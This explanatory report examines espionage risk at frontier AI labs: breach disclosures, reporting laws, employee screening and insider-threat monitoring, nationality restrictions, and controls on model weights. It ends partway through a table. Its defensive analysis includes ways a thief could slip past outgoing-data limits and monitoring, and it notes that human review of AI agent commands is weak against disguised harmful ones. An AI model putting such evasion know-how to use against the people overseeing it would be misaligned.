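GZERO Media reported that some employees worried China could do what a lone hacker had done. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, wrote a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab" about how China could infiltrate the company and study its technology. Fortune (2024) reported that the breach led him to send a memo to the board. Reuters' sources said he shared the memo with some board members after the breach, so he may have written it earlier. OpenAI dismissed him in spring 2024. He said he lost his job because he had raised these concerns. OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said the concerns had not led to his departure and that the company disagreed with claims he had since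 made about its work.

Aschenbrenner warned that China could easily learn OpenAI's secrets. Although his title sounds like an accusation, he did not claim to have found a spy, and neither did the five people who spoke to Reuters. Some employees had raised concerns even before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some concluded from talking to leaders that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about these concerns. These accounts make it more likely that OpenAI would have missed an infiltration, so the fact that it found none is weaker evidence that none occurred.

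### Statements by Anthropic and other companies

Anthropic had to make a similar statement in October 2026. Cathedral, a start-up that sells cyber operations to the US government, told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's systems under a programme that pays outsiders to find security flaws. Its AI agents took less than 12 hours to find a way in through other companies' business software, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. They reached meeting transcripts, salary information and Slack messages.

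Anthropic replied that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, but not source code or weights. It also said, "Our monitoring flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us", and that it had shut off access "the same day". "Some" suggests that the monitoring missed the rest. Inc. Russia left out "some" in its summary and reported that the monitoring had detected Cathedral's activity. "The same day" could mean the day of the first alert or the day of Cathedral's report, and neither reading shows how long Cathedral had already had access.

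As with OpenAI's two incidents, Anthropic's reassurance was about weights and code, but the intruders had reached conversations. Cathedral said the Slack messages included discussions of Anthropic's most advanced models. Press accounts of Anthropic's reply mention business contacts and basic account records, but not those discussions. Both companies had an interest in how serious the break-in sounded, because Cathedral sells security services and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

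Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger and failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. If that is right, Cathedral left things out of a report it volunteered, and a spy would not have reported the break-in at all. The break-in is one of the few public tests of whether Anthropic's monitoring can detect an intruder. It shows that the monitoring can detect part of an intrusion, but one case is far from enough to estimate the probability of detection.

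In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic describes the risk of infiltration more directly. It warns investors that people could seek jobs under false identities to reach confidential data, and that employees could come under pressure to share it, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Companies commonly list a wide range of risks in these filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show whether either has happened at Anthropic.

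Google acknowledged the theft in March 2024, after Ding's arrest, saying it had found that he "stole numerous documents" and had "quickly referred the case to law enforcement". The referral was quick only if counted from Google's discovery of the main theft, which came more than 19 months after the first upload.

Meta said much less in 2023, when someone posted online the weights of its first LLaMA model, which it had shared only with approved researchers. It said that some people had tried to get around its approval process, but it did not confirm that the posted files were real, although anyone could download them. xAI, by contrast, sued a former engineer in August 2025, accusing him of taking confidential files before he was due to join OpenAI. A lawsuit gives outsiders more to check than a press statement, because the company has to describe the alleged theft and the accused can respond.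 Neither the LLaMA leak nor xAI's lawsuit involved an allegation of foreign spying.

### Good reasons for saying little

OpenAI had a strong reason to keep quiet when it found the recorder. Prosecutors say Alfozan came back to check the device on 5 October, in front of a newly installed camera. An announcement on 1 October would have warned whoever planted the device not to return, and might have given that person time to leave the country.

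A company must also consider the suspect's rights. Someone who downloaded unusual files may have had a good reason, and a false accusation of spying could end his career and expose the company to a defamation claim. OpenAI did not name Alfozan in its post. If only a few employees share a nationality, a vague statement about "a foreign national" could identify one of them or cast suspicion on all.

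Finally, a detailed statement can help future spies. If a company says that it keeps no records for a particular storage system, they learn where they can copy files without being recorded. Cathedral and Anthropic had a similar reason not to name the business software involved until its makers had fixed it.

Most of these reasons weaken with time, because a company can usually say more once a suspect has been arrested or cleared, or a flaw has been fixed. The reasons also don't explain OpenAI's silence about the 2023 breach very well, since the company had not asked the FBI to investigate.

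### What a checkable statement would contain

A company could protect its investigations and still say enough for an outsider to judge its search. An invented example might read:

> From January to June 2026, we reviewed file access, outgoing transfers and building entry for all 4,000 employees and 600 contractors. We did not search personal devices or suppliers' systems. Records for one storage system are missing for 3–19 March. Colleagues posing as thieves copied marked files 20 times without warning our investigators, who detected 11 of these incidents within 30 days. We found no other unexplained transfers of weights, code or research documents. An outside firm chose the tests, read the full results and has published its own opinion.

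The list of systems shows that this search would have missed recordings on a personal laptop. A spy who copied files from the one storage system in mid-March might also have left no trace. OpenAI's October post did not include this kind of information.

Catching the testers in 11 of 20 tests suggests a detection probability of 55%. At that rate, finding no evidence would lower a 50% starting estimate of the chance of infiltration to 31%. With only 20 tests, the true detection rate could reasonably lie anywhere from 32% to 77%, so the revised estimate could lie anywhere from 41% to 19%. The detection rate also applies only to thieves who copy files as the testers did. Estimating the chance of catching a spy who memorizes research or hides a microphone would require a different test.

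A company could run easy tests or leave out the ones it failed, so the outside reviewer should choose the tests and see sensitive details that the public version omits. It is still a problem if the company pays the reviewer and can replace it after a bad report.

The security audits that business customers ask for do not check for infiltration. In a standard audit, such as SOC 2, accountants check a sample of a company's controls, for instance whether it removed access from people who left. A laboratory could pass even if an employee authorized to read its research secrets was giving them to a foreign intelligence service.

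### What the government knows and what it passes on

Laboratories depend on government agencies to warn them about some spies, so the attention those agencies pay to the industry matters. Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee on 21 July 2026 that US agencies needed to put more resources into protecting AI companies from espionage (Defense One, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, 2026). The hearing was about threats to the United States 25 years after the September 11 attacks.

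Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in President Trump's first term, said the work of catching spies had "lagged way behind" because fighting terrorism had drawn resources away from tracking China's efforts to place people in American firms. Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said AI would also change how agencies detect human spies.

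These former officials know how intelligence agencies work, but in Defense One's account none of them identified a spy at an AI laboratory, and they could not have discussed classified cases at a public hearing. Their testimony is therefore good evidence that experienced people expect China to target the laboratories, but weak evidence that it has succeeded. Defense One adds that the White House had told security agencies to help protect American AI, but had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework like the one for quantum technology, where executive orders gave the FBI and intelligence agencies specific tasks.

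Agencies can warn companies privately, as Western officials reportedly did at Twitter in 2015. In October 2024 President Biden ordered agencies to give AI developers timely information about cyber threats and foreign spying, and in April 2026 Kratsios promised to share intelligence about distillation. But a classified warning can usually go only to people with security clearances, who are not allowed to repeat it to uncleared colleagues running the search. The agency may also withhold the suspect's name to protect its source, which leaves the company warned about a spy without knowing where to look.

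A spokesperson who says there is no evidence may not know about such a warning. The few colleagues who do know cannot correct the statement in public. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a laboratory has received no warnings or is keeping one secret.

Members of the congressional intelligence committees can question agencies in closed sessions, but they must also keep the answers secret. The agencies themselves may know little if companies do not report what they find. In 2023 OpenAI had the records of the intrusion and the FBI had the means to investigate who was behind it, but they never compared what they knew.

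### When companies must disclose an incident

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate developers of the most advanced models. The EU code of practice is a voluntary way for such developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. US securities rules cover publicly traded companies. None of the four specifically requires a company to report a suspected spy.

| Rule | What a company must report | To whom, and how soon | A suspected spy with no known theft |
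|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | access to or theft of weights that leads to death or injury, and some other dangerous incidents | state emergency office, 15 days | no |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | largely the same incidents | state office, 72 hours | no |
| EU code of practice | serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model, including theft of weights | EU AI Office, 5 days | no |
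| US securities rules | cybersecurity incidents important to investors | the public, 4 business days after the company decides the incident is important | usually no |

Under California's SB 53, a developer would not have to report a foreign service's theft of model weights if nobody was hurt. Any reports that are filed are exempt from public records requests, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The law's ban on materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risks may be more useful than its reporting rule. A developer that denied a theft of weights it knew about might break that ban, though the law protects reasonable statements made in good faith.

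New York's legislature first passed a broader version of the RAISE Act. It would have covered theft of weights that showed an increased risk of critical harm, even before anyone was hurt. Amendments in 2026 brought the law closer to California's.

The EU code comes closest to requiring companies to report espionage, because they must report a theft of model weights even if no one is injured. A company must also report if it has good reason to suspect that its model was involved in a serious breach. But the code is about models, so a company probably wouldn't have to report a spy who took only research plans or recordings. The reports go to regulators. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter that contains these duties, and Meta refused to sign.

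Only the securities rules require a public announcement. They already apply to Google's parent company and Meta, and would apply to OpenAI and Anthropic once they are listed. A company has to disclose unauthorised activity on its information systems if a reasonable investor would consider it important. It would probably have to disclose that an employee had copied the weights of a flagship model, but not that an employee had repeated a conversation from memory, because that involves no misuse of a computer system. The company does not have to say who it thinks was responsible, and the US attorney general can delay an announcement that would endanger national security.

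Companies that sell shares to the public must also avoid misleading investors about what they already know. In October 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these rules, fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken in. It fined another company, Avaya, $1 million for saying that hackers had accessed a "limited number" of emails without mentioning at least 145 files they had also accessed. So if Anthropic knew of an important case in which someone had joined under a false identity, telling investors only that this "could" happen would be legally risky. This gives readers slightly more reason to trust the filing than a social media post, but the company can't disclose a spy it hasn't found.

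Companies that hold a US facility clearance, which they need for classified contracts, must promptly report to the FBI any actual, probable or possible espionage at any of their locations. A laboratory with such a clearance could not lawfully keep a suspected spy to itself, as OpenAI did with the 2023 hacker. The public would still not find out unless prosecutors brought charges or someone disclosed it.

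## Screening and monitoring employees

A laboratory can look for spies among job applicants, current staff and departing staff. Checks on applicants cover only their past, so they cannot catch someone who becomes a spy after joining, as Ames and Hanssen did. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up sells software for detecting insider risks, told the *Wall Street Journal* that companies have traditionally verified who a person is and then trusted what that person does, according to Mint. Checks after hiring can catch some of the spies that applicant checks miss, but most of the people they flag will be innocent.

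### Checks on applicants

An identity check confirms that an applicant is the person named on the documents. It is the best defence against North Korea's false applicants, but it cannot detect a real graduate sent by a foreign service under his own name.

A background check covers an applicant's past. Usually an outside firm confirms degrees and earlier jobs, then searches court records and sanctions lists. This can expose an invented career or a fraud conviction, but it did not expose the North Korean whom KnowBe4 hired, and it would not expose a student with a genuine doctorate and a secret arrangement with an intelligence officer.

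A government security clearance requires a much more thorough investigation. Applicants list their foreign relatives, contacts, travel and debts, and investigators interview people who know them. The US government investigates only people who need access to classified information, so a laboratory cannot request clearances for its whole staff.

According to Infobae's account of the podcast, Coxon said the companies run no background checks on employees. Taken literally, that conflicts with the companies' own documents. OpenAI (2023) told staff and applicants in a privacy notice that it verifies identity, the right to work and references, and that vetting, "where carried out", could include credit, sanctions and criminal records. OpenAI's *Personnel Security Specialist*, a 2026 job advert, states that applicants will undergo background checks. Anthropic lists background check information among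 the data it collects from applicants, and told them in a separate notice that it may screen people against public or government databases before making a formal offer.

These documents describe what the companies may do but do not prove that anyone checked a particular employee. Coxon's complaint is harder to dismiss in the milder version NDTV reported, that the laboratories operate with "minimal security vetting". None of the checks OpenAI listed would reveal a friendship with a foreign official or a threat to a relative.

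Some staff face more than the ordinary checks. OpenAI employs people to manage government clearances for colleagues who work on classified projects. The EU code of practice requires background checks on employees and contractors who could access the weights of unreleased models, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals.

On 19 June 2024, two years before Coxon spoke, the *Financial Times* reported that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of applicants and existing staff, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Firms Tighten Staff Scrutiny Over China Spying Concerns*. The newspaper relied on people who worked directly with the companies. It is not clear which checks the companies added.

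CTech's *Tech titans tighten security as Chinese espionage escalates* describes a tool that employers can buy from Strider Technologies, a company in Utah. Strider gathers information about foreign recruitment schemes, including hundreds of Chinese talent programmes, and flags people who may have links to them. The employer can then look into a flagged person's family, finances abroad and travel. This might uncover an undisclosed post at a Chinese institute, but it could also lead to heavy scrutiny of someone whose only link to China is a parent who lives there.

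The former national security adviser H.R. McMaster told the *Financial Times* that the threat from Chinese intelligence was "absolutely real". *OpenAI melhora processo de recrutamento por temer espiões chineses* (Lopes, 2024) notes that he also advises Strider. That role gave him a commercial reason to stress the danger, though he may still be right.

### Declarations, travel and foreign contacts

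Many employers ask staff to declare outside jobs, companies they own and other conflicts of interest. Google's contract restricted outside work, but Ding did not tell Google about his two Chinese companies. Declarations are useful even when people lie on them, because a company can prove that an employee concealed a second job much more easily than that he stole a design, and it can dismiss him for the concealment alone.

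An employee recruited in his third year may have filled in his first declaration truthfully. If the company asks again every year, he has to lie or give up the payments. The company can compare his answer with public business registers and conference programmes. A search for Ding's name might have turned up his pitch to investors.

People with US security clearances must also report foreign travel, close and continuing contacts with foreigners, and any approach by a foreign intelligence service. OpenAI's personnel security staff handle such reports for employees on classified work. A laboratory could ask all its employees to do the same, but researchers from abroad would have to report contact with their own parents, and security staff would soon have more reports than they could read. A narrower rule could cover contact with officials, paid offers from strangers and repeated questions about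 confidential work.

Even then, the company would have to judge the reports it received. NDTV carried a Reuters report that a Saudi royal in regular contact with Alfozan had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. AI engineers often get job offers, and most are genuine. If Alfozan had reported this one, OpenAI might have looked harder at his searches about Saudi officials, or it might have concluded that he was naturally curious about them because he was considering a job in Saudi Arabia.

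Reporting rules also depend on someone being willing to enforce them against senior people. A hiring check is unlikely to cover a company's founder, and few employees are in a position to ask a chief executive about a personal relationship that might pose a security risk.

### Training

OpenAI trains its staff on the assumption that spies will approach them from outside. Company leaders have warned employees that people might offer them money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them, according to Mint. In one story, a foreign intelligence service sent a blonde woman with champagne to the hotel room of an American diplomat in Russia. When he turned her away, it sent a redhead, and then a young man. Anthropic and Google have given their employees similar warnings.

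OpenAI also tells staff not to wear its logo outside the office and to use laptop privacy screens on public transport. They must wipe whiteboards after meetings in case a foreign intelligence service has recruited kitchen or cleaning staff. Employees get frequent reminders, some through Slack.

The precautions make it harder for a stranger to identify an employee on a train or read a diagram on a whiteboard. They do much less against a colleague who attended the meeting and already knows what the diagram shows. Removing a logo also has limited value when the employee's employer and job title are on a networking site.

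The stories may help more, because an employee who recognises the playground conversation can report it before he has done anything wrong. But he has to expect help if he does. Someone who has already accepted a consulting fee has more to lose by coming forward, unless the company has promised to treat early reports leniently. OpenAI was giving this training before Alfozan's arrest, and if prosecutors are right, it did not deter him.

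### Behavioural monitoring

Companies record much of what their staff do. OpenAI's 2023 notice covered camera footage, building entries, keystrokes, downloads and printing. OpenAI said it did not generally look at such data routinely, but could when investigating a possible policy breach. Records kept this way help investigators who already have a suspect, as Google's did with Ding, but do not help them identify one.

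OpenAI has since advertised for staff who could search more actively. In an advert online in January 2025, *Insider Risk Investigator*, it asked for experience with user behaviour analytics, software that learns how a person or team normally works and flags departures from that pattern. In a 2026 advert, *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response*, it sought someone to write rules for detecting misuse of access and theft of intellectual property, measure how well they work and adjust them. Both adverts suggest a serious effort, but they do not show how many thefts the software would catch.

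Such software is good at detecting sudden changes. An engineer who opens the records of 5,500 users in one day, as Alzabarah did at Twitter, should stand out. An employee whom a foreign service recruits after he is hired may also begin to open files he never needed before, and no pre-employment check could have revealed that recruitment.

A thief who copies a few files every week from the start is harder to notice, because the software may treat this as his normal behavior. Comparing him with colleagues in the same job would help, unless the job gives all of them a reason to read the same files. The software also cannot detect what he memorizes or photographs with his own phone.

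In May 2025 Anthropic said its monitoring included central logs, automatic alerts and honeypots. A honeypot is a decoy that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so it should cause few false alarms. About 5% of Anthropic's employees then worked on security or closely related tasks. In its security standard at the time, Anthropic promised strong protection against ordinary thieves among its staff but explicitly excluded insiders whom a state had compromised. It rewrote the policy containing that standard in February 2026.

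### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a laboratory has 5,000 employees and two of them work for a foreign service. Its software flags 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. On average it will flag

0.9 × 2 = 1.8 agents and 0.01 × 4,998 ≈ 50 innocent employees.

That makes about 52 flags, of which about two are correct. A flagged employee therefore has roughly a 3.5% chance of being an agent, compared with 0.04% for an employee picked at random. The flag is strong evidence, but there is still about a 96.5% chance that the person is innocent.

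If the laboratory had no agents, the software would still produce about 50 flags, so a security team cannot tell from the number of flags whether the laboratory has an agent. If the software wrongly flags a new random 1% of employees each month, about 570 innocent employees will be flagged at least once within a year.

The company can make the software less sensitive. Suppose it then flags only 0.1% of innocent employees but catches just half of the agents. It would flag about six people, only one of them an agent, and miss the other agent. Better software could reduce both kinds of error, but to catch 90% of agents and be right in half of its flags, it could wrongly flag only about one innocent employee in 2,800.

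### Investigating a flag

Investigators should start with records, because questioning all 52 people would warn the agents and frighten everyone else. They can check whether the files belonged to a project the employee had just joined, whether colleagues opened the same ones, and whether any data left the company. OpenAI's advert describes investigators working with its legal and human resources staff, who may know about a transfer or a new assignment that explains the access.

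If this second check keeps 80% of the agents on the list and 5% of the innocent people, about four names remain, of which 1.4 on average are agents. The two checks together catch 72% of agents, compared with 90% for the software alone, because investigators sometimes accept a false explanation. These figures also assume that the second check relies on different evidence. If investigators only look again at the download that caused the flag, they will learn much less.

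Before confronting anyone still under suspicion, the company needs to copy the logs and be ready to take the laptop and cut off access. Ding downloaded the stolen files again after Google questioned him. If the evidence points to a foreign government, the company should probably call the FBI before questioning the employee, since agents can watch a suspect and obtain bank records that an employer cannot.

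If each flag takes 20 hours to investigate, 52 flags would take one investigator half a year. The harm to an innocent employee can be much worse than the lost time. He may lose a promotion or access to his project without learning why. If he is on an H-1B, a common work visa, and loses his job, he usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change his immigration status or leave the country.

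Wrongly clearing an agent is also harmful, because colleagues may trust him more afterwards, as they did Ames. A company should therefore record that it found no evidence for a particular suspicion, and keep the file in case another arises.

After Alfozan's arrest, the security consultant Randy Watt told the *Wall Street Journal*, "Catching one guy means there are half a dozen out there." His estimate would be about right if companies catch one spy in seven, but nobody has measured that rate. Watt also treats Alfozan as a spy, though prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying.

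### When an employee leaves

On an employee's last day, a company normally closes his accounts, collects his laptop and reminds him that he must still keep its secrets. It may also search his recent downloads, because people often copy files shortly before they leave. OpenAI's notice lists exit interviews among its staff records. An interview could reveal that the employee is joining a competitor or has a grievance that someone else might exploit.

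None of this recovers what he copied two years earlier, erases what he remembers, or ends his friendships. Abouammo kept passing Saudi requests to his former colleagues after he left Twitter, so staff need to know that a former colleague is an outsider. Departures are common at AI laboratories, and most lead only to another job. OpenAI and Apple have been in court over claims that employees who moved between them took confidential files, and those claims can be explained without a foreign government's involvement.

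### The case for restricting access by nationality

Some people think employees whom a foreign government could easily threaten should have no access to valuable secrets. Several Trump administration officials have called the employment of Chinese nationals at AI companies a security weakness. An analyst quoted in Saxena's *Google, OpenAI Scrutinise Staff Amid Fear of China Spying* argued that ties to certain countries can make people exploitable "even if they do not want to cause the company harm".

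Restrictions based on citizenship could stop some thefts. Ding was a Chinese citizen, so he would not have had access to Google's chip designs if Google had barred Chinese citizens from seeing them. A ban would also force China's intelligence services to recruit from a smaller group, mostly people with fewer relatives within reach of Chinese officials. A laboratory could limit the ban to a few hundred sensitive posts and employ Chinese researchers in others.

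The same dispute is under way at the US national laboratories, which are government research sites, not AI companies. In June 2026 the Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee asked the energy secretary to curb Chinese nationals' access to them. According to *Chinese Access to US Labs Draws Senate Scrutiny* (2026), the senators cited more than 5,000 visits by Chinese nationals in the 2025 financial year, as well as China's National Intelligence Law. They have introduced the GATE Act, which would restrict access for people from countries the United States treats as adversaries. The number of visits measures possible opportunities for spying and doesn't show how many visitors stole anything.

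### What US law already requires

Under US export rules, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country, which is known as a *deemed export*. For example, a company may need a licence before a Chinese engineer on a work visa can see certain methods for making chips. The rule does not apply to permanent residents, refugees or people granted asylum, or to published information. For several kinds of skilled-worker visa, the sponsoring employer must state whether the job would require such a licence.

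These rules were not written with AI models in mind. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of the most powerful unpublished models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw the rule. Much of what a language-model researcher knows is also hard to fit into a list of controlled technologies.

SpaceX, which Coxon held up as an example, must follow the stricter export rules for military technology because they cover rockets. These rules restrict access based on a person's legal status and do not test loyalty. A British engineer on a work visa needs government permission to see the designs, but a permanent resident from Shanghai does not. In 2023 the US Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had refused to hire refugees and people with asylum and had wrongly claimed that export law prevented it from doing so. The department dropped the case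 in 2025.

An AI laboratory could not simply copy SpaceX. Federal law generally forbids employers from rejecting American citizens, refugees and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation or government contract requires them to. People on temporary visas have less protection, and an employer may decline to sponsor any visas. But an employer that sponsored French engineers and refused Chinese ones could face a claim of national-origin discrimination. A general ban on Chinese nationals would probably need a government order.

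### How many researchers a ban would affect

MacroPolo's figure of 38% for the share of top AI researchers in the United States who come from China is from 2022. In October 2026, Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA* and UDN both made it seem more recent by presenting it beside a figure of 27% from "three years ago". The 27% figure is from 2019.

MacroPolo sampled authors whose papers were accepted by NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and classed them by where they earned their first degree. Its 38% figure therefore includes university professors and people who have since become American citizens, but excludes Chinese citizens who earned their first degree abroad. The figure doesn't show how many OpenAI or Anthropic employees a ban would exclude, and the share may have changed in four years. But it is good evidence that American AI research depends heavily on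 people who grew up in China.

A ban could also send some of those people to work for the rival it was meant to hold back. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lost his security clearance in 1950 because officials suspected him of being a Communist. The United States let him go to China in 1955, and he went on to lead China's missile programme.

### Spies of other nationalities

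Abouammo was an American citizen, as were Ames, Hanssen and Montes. Alzabarah was Saudi, and so is Alfozan. Xiaorong You, who stole the coating formulas, was born in China but had become an American citizen, so a rule based on citizenship would have let her through. A rule based on birthplace might have stopped her, but it would also treat millions of Americans as suspects.

Restricting access by nationality would affect mostly innocent people, even if every agent were a Chinese national. Suppose 1,000 of the 5,000 employees in the earlier example are Chinese nationals, including both agents. The company would have to restrict 998 innocent people to stop the two agents. That might be reasonable for access to one file that very few people need, but ruinous for access to a whole research programme. Foreign services could also adapt by recruiting more people of other nationalities.

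### The China Initiative

In November 2018, the US Justice Department began the China Initiative to counter trade secret theft and economic espionage. The initiative dealt with prosecutions, not hiring, but it shows what can happen when investigators start with a country. By late 2021, *MIT Technology Review* had found 77 cases, of which only 19 included a charge of trade secret theft or economic espionage. Many others concerned scientists accused of hiding Chinese grants or jobs. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage. About a quarter of the defendants had been convicted, although many cases were still open.

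Several prosecutions collapsed. Prosecutors accused Anming Hu, an engineering professor at the University of Tennessee, of concealing his work for a Chinese university. The jury could not agree, and a judge acquitted him in September 2021, after the university had already dismissed him. In January 2022 prosecutors dropped their case against Gang Chen of MIT after learning that he had not been required to disclose the links he was accused of hiding.

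The initiative also had successes. In November 2021 a jury convicted Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of trying to steal aircraft engine technology. A Chinese-born engineer at GE Aviation, whom Xu had tried to recruit, helped the FBI catch him. A company that treated every Chinese-born engineer as a suspect would make this kind of help less likely.

The department ended the programme in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, the head of its national security division, said he had seen no sign of bias in its decisions, but that grouping the cases under China's name had created a harmful impression of the department. That winter, Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed about 1,300 academics of Chinese descent at American universities. Of those who answered, 42% were afraid to conduct research and 61% had thought about leaving the country. People with strong feelings may have been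 more likely to answer, and some who thought about leaving may have stayed.

### Whether restrictions reduce theft

There is no good public measurement of whether restrictions by nationality reduce theft. A researcher would have to compare similar organisations with and without restrictions, and know about the thefts those organisations had missed. A fall in known cases could mean that fewer people were stealing or that investigators were looking less.

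The intelligence agencies' experience is an imperfect substitute for such a study. Their citizenship rules did not keep out Ames, Hanssen or Montes, but nobody knows how many more spies there would have been without those rules. The agencies also used other checks, so nobody can isolate the effect of the citizenship rules.

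## Limiting access to model weights and research secrets

Screening and monitoring will miss some spies, so a laboratory also needs to limit what any one employee can take. These limits protect model weights much better than research secrets, because very few people need their own copy of the weights, but researchers cannot do their jobs without knowing the methods.

### Who may open what

Under a *need-to-know* rule, people can open only the files that their work requires. In the earlier example, where one employee in 2,000 was a spy, there was just under a 10% chance that at least one of the 200 people who could read the best research secrets was a spy. Cutting the group to 50 lowers that chance to about 2.5%, although an intelligence service that learned who the 50 were would concentrate on them.

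The rule works well for weights, because most people who work with a model can send it prompts through an internal service without access to the file. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports, without giving figures, that the company has reduced the number of accounts with permanent ("standing") access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Some of these accounts belonged to programs rather than people, and an employee who can change what such a program does may not need access of his own.

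Research is harder to divide up. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that OpenAI employees working on the o1 model had to check that a colleague belonged to the project before discussing it in shared parts of the office. A spy on the project would still learn what the team discussed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist to know only what his own task required, but the physicist Robert Oppenheimer persuaded him to allow open discussion inside Los Alamos so that the scientists could solve problems together. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, who both passed secrets to the Soviet Union, worked there.

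A laboratory can also require a second employee to approve each request for access. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists this among ten controls that protect its weights. If all 200 people in the example needed such approval, a spy would need an accomplice, and the chance that the group contains two spies is about 0.5%. That figure assumes the two were recruited separately, but an intelligence service could use its first recruit to find the second.

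A careless colleague is probably the bigger weakness. Anthropic's employees often review commands before Claude Code, its programming tool, runs them. Anthropic judged this review weak against even simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, probably because nearly all the commands are harmless and people stop paying attention. Requests for access to weights are rarer and more serious, so colleagues may check them more carefully. But even a careful, honest colleague will approve a request from a spy whose job gives him a good reason to make it.

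### Approved software, hardware keys and separate networks

Anthropic allows only approved software to run on employees' devices. This should block a malicious program like the one KnowBe4's North Korean recruit began loading. The restriction would not have stopped Linwei Ding, who used an ordinary notes application. Researchers also regularly write and run new programs, so the company has to approve tools that will run whatever code they are given.

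A hardware key is a small device that an employee needs to sign in. It works only with the genuine website, so a fake sign-in page like the one TA419 sent to policy experts would get nothing useful from it. Anthropic uses these keys, allows only approved company devices to sign in to systems containing weights, and makes people with special privileges in its cloud systems sign in again every hour. These measures don't stop an employee who works for a foreign intelligence service, because he has the key, the device and the right to use both. The keys do help investigators afterwards, because he will find it harder to claim that a hacker stole his password.

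Separating networks keeps someone who breaks into the sales department's computers from simply moving on to the machines that hold the weights. This seems to have worked in the 2023 breach of OpenAI and in Cathedral's break-in at Anthropic, where the intruders reached employees' messages but, by the companies' own accounts, not the weights.

Some insiders, including the engineers who maintain the boundary, have to work on both sides of it. Anthropic rejects sensitive operations that come from outside approved parts of its network and prevents anyone from writing weights to storage outside its own systems. A similar restriction on confidential documents might have stopped Ding from uploading Google's files to his personal account. An administrator who can change these rules could exempt himself, which is a good reason to require a second person's approval for changes to the rules as well as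 for access to the files.

### The limit on outgoing data

Model weights are very large files, so a laboratory can slow their theft by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced "preliminary" limits of this kind as one of more than 100 security controls. By August 2026 it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic that it had not specifically allowed.

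Transfer time is the size of the file divided by the speed of the connection. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Moving it takes about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second and about 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second. The table compares it with two smaller files, whose sizes are illustrative.

| What leaves | Size | At 1 gigabit per second | At 10 megabits per second |
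|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 9.3 days |
| Source code | 100 megabytes | 0.8 seconds | 80 seconds |
| One page describing a method | 3,000 bytes | 0.00002 seconds | 0.002 seconds |

Nine days gives a security team time to notice the traffic and stop it, but only if someone is monitoring it. The laboratory would have to keep the connection below about 0.76 megabits per second to stretch the transfer to 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage intrusions.

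The limit also has to cover all outgoing connections combined. If ten machines can each send 10 megabits per second, a thief who controls all of them needs less than a day. A thief could also shrink the file by storing each number less precisely. At half a byte per number, the transfer would take less than five days instead of nine, and the copy would probably still work well.

A laboratory can't set such a low limit on all outgoing traffic, because it has to answer its customers. If 100,000 customers each receive 200 characters a second, the answers total 160 megabits per second, enough to carry the whole terabyte in about 14 hours. Customer traffic therefore has to leave through separate machines that cannot read the weights. The laboratory must also copy the weights to new data centres from time to time, and an insider who arranges those copies could send one to the wrong place. Someone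 who gets a storage drive into the data centre and out again avoids the network limit.

None of these measures protects a page of text. The laboratory would have to limit outgoing data to about one bit every 33 seconds to make a single page take nine days, and a researcher could still memorize the page. Some very valuable discoveries may be this short. In December 2026 the NSA said that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to the Turkish newspaper Daily Sabah, though officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. If the discoveries are mathematical, the essential idea might fit in a few pages.

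### Logs and locked rooms

Logging can reveal a theft but does not prevent one. Central logs like Anthropic's are safer than records kept on each machine, because a thief who controls one machine may be able to erase its records. An insider could still try to avoid detection by copying files during a busy week or asking for access to the logs.

Companies also restrict physical access. Constantin, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that OpenAI walls off parts of its offices with "tented spaces" and turnstiles and separates its private meeting rooms from those open to visitors. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building in Menlo Park that other staff cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. These restrictions keep out curious employees from other departments and reduce the number of people who might overhear something.

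It does nothing about a spy who works in the building. Access rules can also fail in simple ways. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan entered OpenAI's executive meeting room more than once without permission. Banning personal phones and recorders from the most sensitive rooms would help more than a turnstile there, if someone enforces the ban for executives too.

### RAND's five security levels

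Analysts usually compare how well laboratories protect their weights using a scale from RAND, a research institute with long ties to the US government's national security agencies. Its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the attackers a laboratory at each level could probably stop. RAND described the attackers by their people, time and money because a label like "state hackers" covers everything from a junior team to the best operation a major power can mount.

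| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
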